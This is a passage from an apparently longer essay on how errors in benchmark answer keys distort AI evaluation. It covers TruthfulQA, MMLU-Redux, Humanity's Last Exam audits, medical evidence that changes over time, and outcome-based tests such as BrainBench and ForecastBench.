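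TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists popular errors by checking its answers against reference works. This method is sensible for most of the questions. The benchmark's writers chose topics on which popular belief and reference works disagree, and the reference works are almost certainly right about knuckle-cracking or broken mirrors. A good score is decent evidence that a model does not simply repeat what most people say, but it does not show that the model would notice a mistake in an encyclopedia.

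For a few questions, no reference work could settle the answer. When GPT-J, a small model from 2021, answered "Yes, I am" to the question "Are you conscious?", the evaluators marked the answer false. Most researchers would have agreed about such a simple model. But nobody had measured GPT-J's consciousness, so the answer key recorded a widely shared opinion.

### A shortcut in the multiple-choice version

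Even an answer key with no mistakes can produce a misleading score if the right answer can be found without any knowledge of the subject. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gave each question one correct answer and several incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect answers paraphrased one another because the writers had first collected them for marking free-form replies.

A test-taker can use two tricks to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject. The first is to rule out any option that implies another, since it cannot be the only correct answer. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies that water can be turned into wine, so a test-taker can rule it out without any view on miracles. The second is to choose the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" among several options about drowning, falling into a lake or falling in love with one's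 reflection.

A critic tested these tricks on 256 of the questions. Random guessing would get 22.4% of them right. A simple rule that applied both tricks and then guessed among the remaining options could in theory get 79.6% right without seeing the questions, though the critic later found a mistake in his labelling and thought this figure might be slightly too high. When he had a language model apply the rule, it got about two thirds right, still more than the 60% GPT-4 scored on its release.

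Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, accepted the criticism and published a version with only two options per question, one true and one false, similar in length and style where possible. They explained that the original method scored each answer separately, by the probability the model gave it, so the model never saw the options side by side. The problem arose when other researchers began to show models the whole list and ask them to pick.

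They also argued that models had probably not been using the tricks. Models' scores on the old and new versions were very closely correlated, which is fairly good evidence. They added that nearly all models did better with two options, whereas a model that relied on the extra options should have done worse without them. This second argument is weaker, because guessing gets 50% with two options and much less with five or six. They still recommended the new version, since future models might learn the tricks. Later work found that test-takers can game that version too.

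### Copying mistakes in MMLU

Other tests contain plain mistakes in their answer keys. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students gathered from free online exams, textbooks and quizzes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject. The resulting collection is called MMLU-Redux.

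The experts sorted the faults into five types. Some questions were unclear, such as one about "equation 16" that omitted the equation. Some had garbled options, often because a program had split one option into two. Others had more than one correct option, or had none, perhaps because someone had removed it when reducing five choices to four. The remaining questions were sound, but the key gave the wrong answer.

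More than 9% of the questions in the sample were faulty, and Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is. The fault rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. According to the key, the best way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola was to send European and American army teams to West Africa. The question apparently came from a textbook quiz, which gives a different answer. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

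Such mistakes can change which model appears best. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, ranked 16th on all the sampled virology questions but first on the sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized these questions during training. If so, they are real cases of models getting credit for copying the key's mistakes.

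The checkers did not always agree about what counted as a fault. Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For three checkers judging whether questions were faulty, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. A logician can work out whether two formulas are equivalent, but the answer to a question about sexual behaviour may depend on which survey one reads. Reference works also contradict each other. On how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, Our World in Data appeared to support the answer key, but Transparency International's survey contradicted it.

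The checkers traced questions to their original sources wherever possible. This is a good way to find answers that a program has changed by mistake, such as a B turned into a C. It would not reveal an error about Ebola in a virology textbook, because the answer key would match the textbook.

### The case for experts

A virologist reading the MMLU key would probably have questioned the answer about the army teams. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that test makers should involve experts from the beginning. In their view, people outside a field do not know which aspects of an answer matter and cannot write questions that test for them. Outsiders' questions may be difficult, but only in ways that outsiders understand.

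The evidence comes from a small study of hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported. The study used 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis, with answers from a political practitioner and a board-certified physician. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. An automatic system gave each answer 12 scores, including how many factual claims it contained and how many references supported them.

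On the medical questions, the system rated the physician as more prone to hallucination than the model. It counted about three times as many factual claims in his answers, and he cited nothing. When the researchers asked what he would cite if required, he said "med school". Doctors do not give patients references, and they often mention several possible diagnoses before ordering tests, which the system counted as speculation. Training a model on these scores would therefore teach it to sound less like a doctor.

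This is a good argument against scoring systems that non-experts design around the appearance of evidence, but it does not show that the physician's diagnoses were right. Norman and colleagues took his answers as ground truth, and the researchers had made up the medical questions from public material, so no patient's later health could confirm or refute him. Norman and colleagues also define a hallucination partly by the judgement of a qualified expert. Under that definition, Vera's claim about the shell would count as a hallucination if a geologist who had not seen her ledger judged it false.

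A question about voter registration has one correct answer, fixed by law, but Norman and colleagues concede that a doctor may have no definite answer before the test results arrive. They think an answer key should reflect this uncertainty. Most keys, including those that specialists write, still give one answer per question.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a much larger attempt to have experts write the test. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed to the exam's 2,500 public questions. Each contributor had to supply an answer and a detailed explanation. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees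 then read the submissions in their fields.

Before sending a question to reviewers, the organisers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if the models' answers matched the key. They wanted hard questions, but this filter could also let through questions with wrong keys, since a correct answer would not match. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000, or 2,800, had a wrong key that no model matched. All of them would pass and make up more than a fifth of the 13,000, leaving the reviewers to find them.

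The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its own system on the exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse then used its literature-search system and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without pictures. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

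FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The organisers ran their own check and, in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), estimated the error rate at about 18%. Even at that lower rate, a model that answered every question correctly should be marked correct on only about 82% of them. The two estimates differ enough to suggest that the auditors partly disagreed about what counts as an error.

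FutureHouse's method is also biased towards published opinion. The exam's rules allow questions based on unpublished research. A contributor who had just discovered that a standard account of some enzyme was wrong could have submitted a correct answer, and an auditor who relied on the literature would have counted it as contradicted. Such cases are probably rare among the 30%, since careless answers are much more common than discoveries, but an auditor could not tell the two apart from the literature alone.

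### Rechecking the exam with stronger models

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Specialists first judged each question, answer and explanation. The researchers also had several newer models attempt every question repeatedly, to see where the models' answers differed sharply from the key. If a question looked faulty but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections and another group decided between them.

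Only 668 questions passed without any change. The researchers corrected 1,143, in some cases only in the explanation, and could not settle the other 689. Most faults in the answers were straightforward mistakes rather than vagueness or formatting problems. Such mistakes made up about 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

The original answer to one physics question was based on a mix-up between several kinds of energy and gave a negative value for a quantity that must be positive. A correction to a question about speculative decoding is more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second decides how much of it to accept. The question was what share the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently when they check text than when they draft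 it. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the rule for accepting a word compares the two models' probabilities, which are equal in theory. An engineer who ran the experiment might well observe the original answer. The main fault was in the question, which did not specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

Seven models answered the exam's text-only questions before and after the corrections. On questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 47%. Accuracy across all the text-only questions rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. This is about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of these questions had a fault that affected scores.

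All seven models scored higher on the changed questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52% of them right but only 43% overall. This would be expected if many of the changed questions had got into the exam because their keys were wrong, not because they were difficult. Another possible explanation is that the researchers sometimes used models to suggest corrections, which could have moved the new answers towards the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but corrections by an independent team that had not seen the models' answers would provide better evidence.

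The corrections broke a tie but did not otherwise change the order of the models on the whole exam. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an answer key with errors lowers scores but usually preserves the order of models whose scores are far apart. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

The corrections had a larger effect on the measurement of confidence. The organisers had reported that models often answered exam questions incorrectly with high confidence, but an error in the key can make a model look overconfident when its answer is correct. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on a scale where 0 is perfect. On the whole exam it fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the measured overconfidence was real.

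Zhai and colleagues also found that after they repaired a faulty question, models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points on average. Low confidence may therefore help auditors find unclear wording. To find wrong keys, it seems more useful to look for questions where several models confidently agree on a different answer from the key's. This works only if the models do not share the key's mistake.

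### Careless errors and faithful errors

An answer key can be wrong in two ways. It contains a careless error if it does not give the answer that informed experts would give, for example because someone miscopied a letter, misread a paper or made a mistake in a calculation. It contains a faithful error if it accurately records what the experts think but the experts are mistaken. The majority key for Lake Oren contains a faithful error, since 85 geologists did say yes.

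Most of the faults described above were careless errors, partly because the auditors compared keys with the original textbook, with published papers, or with the judgement of other specialists and of models trained on much of the same literature. These comparisons can show that a key departs from expert opinion, but if the whole field is wrong, the sources will agree with the key and the question will pass. The estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty therefore does not measure how often the textbooks behind the other questions were wrong.

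This kind of audit can make a key less accurate. Suppose the geologists wrongly voted "yes" on Lake Oren, but a clerk accidentally entered the correct answer, "no". An auditor who compared the key with the geologists' papers would find the discrepancy and change the answer to "yes".

How test writers choose questions affects the two kinds of error differently. Humanity's Last Exam dropped questions on which models' answers agreed with the key. A model that has learned a field's mistaken consensus will agree with a key that records it, so the filter would have removed many faithful errors while letting careless ones through. TruthfulQA's filter did something similar on a smaller scale. A test made up only of questions that are easy for models would have few careless errors but possibly many faithful ones.

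Auditors can find faithful errors when they can check a claim directly instead of relying on what experts believe. Anyone can work through the two logical formulas in MMLU, for example, and the result does not depend on logicians' opinions. Much of mathematics, which makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, can be checked the same way. Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a suspect answer was right in mathematics, biology and medicine, but they left most suspect answers in engineering and the humanities unsettled. When nobody can yet run a decisive test, as with the question about Lake Oren, a faithful error normally stays in the key until new evidence changes the experts' minds.

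## Studies of answers before and after expert opinion changed

An error shared by the experts in a field is easier to see after they change their minds. Suppose the geologists read Vera's ledger, vote again, and now say that Lake Oren was never part of the sea. An examiner then has two answer keys for the same question. A model that keeps answering "Yes" is marked right under the old key and wrong under the new one, although neither the model nor the lake has changed.

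Researchers can treat a change in expert opinion as a natural experiment, a comparison created by events rather than by an experimenter. They score the same answers against the old and new answer keys, so any difference in score comes from the change in opinion. The comparison shows which version of expert opinion a model's answers resemble, but not whether the new version is true, since experts sometimes give up a correct view. The right answer can also change over time. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, give the example of Korean obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs became available. The older guidelines were not wrong to leave out drugs that were not yet available.

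### Medical questions with an old and a new answer

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) makes this comparison using reviews from Cochrane, an international organization that summarizes medical research. Cochrane reviewers collect the studies on one question, judge their quality and combine their results. They often update a review when new studies appear.

Vladika and colleagues downloaded the abstracts of 16,501 reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to turn each review's objectives into a question and label its conclusions "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They told the model to use "not enough information" only when the reviewers had reached no verdict, not merely because their certainty was low. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 examples and found 95% of the questions and 92% of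 the labels correct.

Cochrane had never updated 12,122 of these reviews. The other 4,379 were successive versions of reviews on 1,535 questions. The verdict had changed on 512 of those questions, or a third. These 512 questions make up the MedChangeQA dataset, which gives each question's latest label and the most recent label that differed from it. The physician and the engineer checked all these labels by hand.

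Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 answered the 512 questions without any documents to consult. The researchers calculated each model's F1 score for each of the three labels. F1 combines the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of questions with that label that it labels correctly. They then averaged the three scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

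| Model | F1 on the old key | F1 on the new key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |

GPT-4o scores more than seven points higher than Llama 3.3 on the old answer key but three points lower on the new one, so a hospital choosing between them on this test would choose differently depending on which key it used.

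Six of the eight models match the old key better, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight have memorized outdated medicine to some extent. The scores alone are weak evidence for this because they are so low, and picking among the three labels at random would score about 33 on either key. The new key also has more "supported" labels than the old one (221 versus 152), so a model that answered "supported" to everything would score 15 on the old key and 20 on the new one. Llama's gain is larger than that, but a preference for one label could explain part of it.

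Other findings make the conclusion more plausible. The models' explanations often cited reviews that were many years old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Most of those years fall well before the models' training data ends, so the data could have included the newer reviews. In OLMo 2's published training text, the titles of older reviews appear more often, presumably because other writers have had longer to cite them. When the researchers supplied current information by adding the first abstract that a PubMed search returned, the five models they tested gained between 3 and 16 points on the new key.

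### Antibiotics for children's urinary infections

One of the 512 questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. The old label is "not enough information" and the new one is "supported". The successive versions of the review do not show researchers discovering that the drugs work, although the change in label makes it look that way.

For the original version of the review, published in 2001, the reviewers found three trials that compared antibiotics with a placebo or no treatment, with 151 children in all. Children on antibiotics had 0.36 times the risk of another infection. The reviewers did not trust this impressive result, because most of the studies had design faults known to exaggerate benefits, and they asked for large, properly randomized trials. By the 2006 version there were five such trials with 406 children, and the figure was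 0.44. The reviewers again asked for large trials. (Vladika and colleagues date this conclusion to 2011, but the same sentence is already in the 2006 version.)

The new label comes from Williams and Craig (2019), *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*. When they combined all the trials, the risk of recurrent infection on antibiotics was 0.75 times the risk without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 1.98, which allows for anything from a large benefit to a near doubling of the risk. They had more confidence in the trials where the staff enrolling children did not know which treatment the next child would get, and in those the ratio was 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95). Williams and Craig concluded that antibiotics "may reduce" the risk, that the benefit may be small, and that doctors must weigh it against the danger of resistant bacteria.

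The label therefore changed from "not enough information" to "supported" while the estimated benefit halved, from a 64% reduction in risk to a 32% reduction. The comparison is rough because the versions do not all count infections in the same way. The reviewers had become more confident in a smaller effect. A doctor who told parents in both 2006 and 2019 that the drugs probably help a little would have given sensible advice each time. If she had to choose one of the three labels and chose "supported", her answer would be wrong under the old key and right under the new one.

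### Why most changed verdicts are not reversals

Since the old and new labels always differ, the totals for each label show how many changes of each kind there were. The 237 questions labelled "not enough information" in the old key must all have changed to "supported" or "refuted", and the 160 with that label in the new key must all have changed from one of those two. The remaining 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

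The most common change was from "not enough information" to a verdict. "Not enough information" describes the studies available at the time, so later studies cannot make it false. If the 2006 reviewers were right that the trials were poor, they are still right, whether or not antibiotics help children. In these 237 cases, the old key contains no medical claim that the new key contradicts.

The 160 withdrawn verdicts count more against the experts, but a withdrawn claim may still be true. In 2014, Cochrane reviewers wrote that the evidence strongly supported changing practice to give premature babies probiotics to prevent a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 version of the review instead called for further large trials. The earlier reviewers seem to have been too confident, though probiotics may well turn out to work. Two versions of a review directly contradict each other only in the 115 outright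 reversals, and even then the older version may be the correct one.

A three-label key represents partial belief poorly. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer's credence that antibiotics help rises from 70% to 85% between two versions of a review, and he writes "supported" at 80% or above. A model that still gives the old credence is off by 15 percentage points, but if it has to choose a label, its answer is completely wrong. If antibiotics do help, the Brier penalty would be 0.09 for the old credence and about 0.02 for the new one, a difference that more fairly reflects how much the reviewer has learned. MedChangeQA therefore gives a stronger reason to ask models how likely a claim is than to distrust the experts who write the reviews.

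### How often trials overturn medical practice

Randomized trials sometimes find that an established medical practice is no better than an older or lesser form of care. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) counted such cases, which they call medical reversals, in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*.

For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. A trial with about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Skin problems and other adverse events were more common with the stockings. Before this trial, a model graded with an answer key that matched the guidelines would have lost points for answering that the stockings might not work.

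Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals, two from 2003 to 2017 and one from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested a new practice and 1,644 tested an established one. The researchers identified 415 tentative reversals and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted. Reviews confirmed just over half of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive or missing for the rest.

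The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials and 24% of the trials of established practices. Neither percentage is the error rate of medical consensus. Researchers rarely spend money on a large trial of an established practice unless somebody doubts it, so plainly effective practices, such as setting broken legs, go untested. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Both tendencies raise the percentages, but the count may also miss many useless practices that were never tested. Some of the 396 cases are weak evidence about expert agreement. They include fitness trackers for weight loss, which were popular with the public, and a sleeping pill that only 16 people took in the trial, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

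The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar study of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals, which were 4% of the 1,542 trials and 13% of the trials of established practices.

MedChangeQA has the same difficulty. The 512 changed verdicts are a third of the questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once, but less than 4% of all 13,657 questions in the larger dataset. Reviewers tend to update a review when there is new evidence, so the higher figure overstates how often verdicts change in general. The lower figure counts questions that were never reviewed again as if their answers had been checked and confirmed. An examiner cannot take an answer key's accuracy from either study, especially if the key's writers deliberately chose settled questions.

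### Showing models the revised guideline

Medical societies also revise their guidelines, and a model may keep repeating the old version. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models can apply a revision when shown it. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. Nearly a third of the changes add a recommendation, and others alter a dose, narrow the group of patients who should get a treatment, or weaken advice that used to be firm.

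Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and asked them to update the recommendation. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the new recommendation and graded whether the answer identified the direction of the change, gave clinically correct advice, and incorporated every important part of the revision.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognized 90.8% and fully incorporated 58.5%. Every model recognized more changes than it fully incorporated, and the gap was widest in Gemma 3 12B, at 37 percentage points. Qwen3-4B had particular trouble when one recommendation replaced another, recognizing 94.5% of these changes but fully incorporating only 41.1%. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers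 with outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but hardly changed how often it fully incorporated a change.

Full incorporation is a strict standard. Two surgeons read 300 of the answers and found that 144 left out or changed an important part of the revision. They judged 61 of these clinically wrong, so the other 83 were incomplete but acceptable. Qwen3-4B also did worse when the new recommendation was long, as one would expect if it often left out details. GPT-5 helped build the benchmark and also marked the answers, which could have introduced errors, but the surgeons found a larger gap than GPT-5 did on the same answers.

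In ChronoEvo, "clinically correct" means consistent with the new guideline. If a medical society had revised its guideline to recommend compression stockings after a stroke, a model would have earned full marks for recommending them and lost marks for objecting. The test measures how faithfully a model turns an authority's written guidance into advice. Hospitals need that skill, but the score does not measure whether patients who follow the advice recover.

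### What a guideline key can measure

The answer key also depends on where the patient lives. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They wrote 731 pairs of cases on which the two editions differ. Seven of Google's Gemini models scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the international versions, even though the prompt named the region. Giving the models the matching edition roughly halved this gap, while giving them the wrong edition made them score lower than they did with no edition.

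Both editions can be reasonable, because a recommendation depends on which drugs a country has approved, what they cost and how much risk people will accept, as well as on facts about the disease. A model that gives British advice to an American patient may have made no factual mistake about the disease. Doctors, too, can depart from the guidance without giving dangerous advice. In the same study, nine primary care physicians working without AI fully followed the guidance in 50.5% of 200 cases, but only 2% of their plans contained a major deviation. When they deviated, they mostly left things out, often in cases from specialist or hospital medicine.

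Naming the guideline and its year in a question can remove some of the ambiguity. Guan and colleagues do this in TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that changed. The answer key cannot go out of date, because what a 2018 guideline recommended will not change, even if it was bad medicine. Models' accuracy on the older guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones.

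An answer key based on a medical guideline can test whether a model can correctly state what a particular body recommends at a given time and place, and whether it can apply that advice to a patient. To use the key as a test of medical truth, an examiner would need separate evidence that following the guideline helps patients.

### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) called it a "FACT" on social media that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" (quoted by beSpacific). WHO was more careful in a scientific brief published the same month, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). There it said that the virus spread mainly through contact and droplets that travel about a metre, but that airborne spread might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. It also called for more research on the air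 in patients' rooms.

WHO was slow to acknowledge wider airborne spread. A group led by the physicist Lidia Morawska presented evidence from superspreading events to WHO in April 2020. According to Nogrady (2024), WHO did not publicly acknowledge the importance of airborne transmission until October 2020, and did not add it to its official document on transmission until December 2021. Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne", which WHO's brief reserved for very small particles that can stay in the air for long periods and travel more than a metre. Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID is airborne?* reports that WHO's revised web page also used the term for infection by inhaling particles at short range. But the social media post gave no technical definition, and most readers would have understood it to mean that they could not catch the virus from the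 air.

A well-informed answer in March 2020 had to combine several pieces of weak evidence. An analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission, but investigators can easily mistake infection across a room for infection by contact. In a laboratory, the virus had survived in fine airborne particles for up to three hours, but a powerful machine had produced the particles, and nobody knew whether a cough would do the same. Some hospitals had found no trace of the virus in the air. WHO's brief noted that the American and European disease control agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. On this evidence, a careful reader might have put the probability of significant airborne spread between perhaps 30% and 70%.

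Such a reader could have said that the virus spreads mainly at close range, that it may also spread through the air, that health agencies disagree about precautions, and that opening windows is sensible in the meantime. This answer doesn't depend on what scientists learned later. It would also have been more useful than WHO's post to someone deciding whether to hold choir practice indoors.

The post can be called unjustified because WHO's own brief did not support such a flat denial. The fact that it was false is not enough to make it unreasonable. Later criticism supports this judgment. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist at the time, said in 2022 that the acknowledgement should have come much earlier on the evidence then available. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2026 that Britain's initial infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact.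 But Swaminathan was criticising the delay, which does not settle how confident anyone should have been in March.

A statement can be false, unjustified at the time, or out of step with the authority, and these faults need not occur together.

| Statement made in March 2020 | False? | Unjustified at the time? | Out of step with WHO's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "COVID-19 is not airborne" | Yes | Yes, as a flat denial | No |
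| "COVID-19 is airborne" | No | Probably, as a flat assertion | Yes |
| "It may be airborne, and nobody has ruled that out" | No | No | Yes |
| "WHO says it is not airborne" | No | No | No |

A marker using an answer key based on WHO's post would have given full marks to the only false statement in the table. With a key based on the revised document, the marker would have rejected that statement and accepted the unqualified claim "COVID-19 is airborne". The cautious third statement was the best answer in March 2020, but a marker who accepted only yes or no would have given it no credit with either key.

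YouTube's COVID-19 rules treated videos that contradicted medical information from WHO or local health authorities as misinformation, including on how the virus spread. Most such videos were probably wrong, and a company with millions of uploads could not assess the evidence for each one. But the rule tested agreement with an authority rather than accuracy. If YouTube had applied it literally, using the March post as the standard, it would have allowed a video that denied airborne spread and prohibited one that presented Morawska's evidence. Evans and colleagues' negligence test, by contrast, could have excused an honest mistake in March but not the same mistake a year later.

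## Tests scored by outcomes and tests scored on reporting expert opinion

Marking answers against a health agency's post measures how well they match the agency's position, but not necessarily whether they are true. Some tests avoid this problem by measuring one thing at a time. Outcome tests score answers only against what actually happened, while report tests ask only what experts think, so a survey of the experts can supply the answer key.

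### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an outcome test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team rewrote each abstract to change its main result but left the background and methods alone. They might replace "decreases" with "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the one with the real result, so guessing gets 50%.

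The human test-takers were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. The models did not choose in words. The researchers gave a model each version separately and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *t* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

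The neuroscientists averaged 63.4% and the models 81.4%, and every model beat the human average. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the description of the experiment. They did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have been online as drafts before training, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for their scores. *SciPredict* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, makes a fairer comparison by matching its human experts to tasks in their own subfields.

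A model could not have reached 81% by imitating neuroscientists' guesses, which were right much less often. The models and the experts also found different items hard, with a correlation in item difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. If the answer key had recorded the experts' predictions, many of the models' correct answers would have counted as mistakes.

Luo and colleagues also call the models calibrated, meaning that a model was right more often when the two perplexities were far apart. This result is useful but weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because a difference in perplexity is not a probability.

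Later work found that much smaller models can do the task, even when trained on reversed text. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers. For some of the models, they spelled every text backwards, so that "brain" became "niarb". The smallest backward model, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. Models trained on normal text did about equally well. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result when researchers reversed the order of the tokens instead of the letters. The neuroscience literature evidently contains regularities that make new results fairly predictable, and a model can learn them without reading as a neuroscientist does, though this doesn't show that it could explain any of the results.

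Each answer in BrainBench's key is a published finding rather than the vote of an expert panel, but the finding may be wrong. The original paper lists unreliable studies among the reasons why neuroscience is hard to predict. Suppose a drug has no effect on memory in mice, but an abstract reports that it impairs memory and the altered version reports that it improves memory. A test-taker would still earn a mark for choosing the original abstract. A test-taker who knew which results neuroscientists tend to obtain and publish would do better on this item than one who knew only how memory works.

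The answer key is always correct about what result the team reported, which is a narrower question than what is true of the brain. An examiner who wanted to test knowledge of the brain itself could limit the test to findings that other laboratories had reproduced, but for most papers that would mean waiting years.

### Forecasting events

The answers to forecasting questions are easier to establish, because nobody has to interpret an experiment. Friday's closing price settles whether a bank's shares closed above $50 that day, regardless of what economists expected. A model that forecasts before the event also cannot have read the answer in its training text. People still have to word the question and choose which record settles it, and some records require judgement. Researchers have to classify each incident in ACLED's data on armed conflict, for example, but they only need to know what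 happened and don't need a theory of why wars start.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses such questions to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. A program generates some questions from data series on prices, economic statistics and conflicts. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Forecasters give probabilities, and the institute grades them with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty.

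By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, equivalent to about a year of progress in models, and projected that models would catch up in November. They caught up in July. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters from the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

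Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. The institute accepts this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company had also complained that people were announcing parity based on a leaderboard that covered only the data-series questions. At that time, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on the prediction-platform questions. Cassi's result in July addresses much of the April complaint.

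Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the old baseline by having professionals compete against AI systems each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from a gap of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker bots lowered the team's score more than the larger team size raised it.

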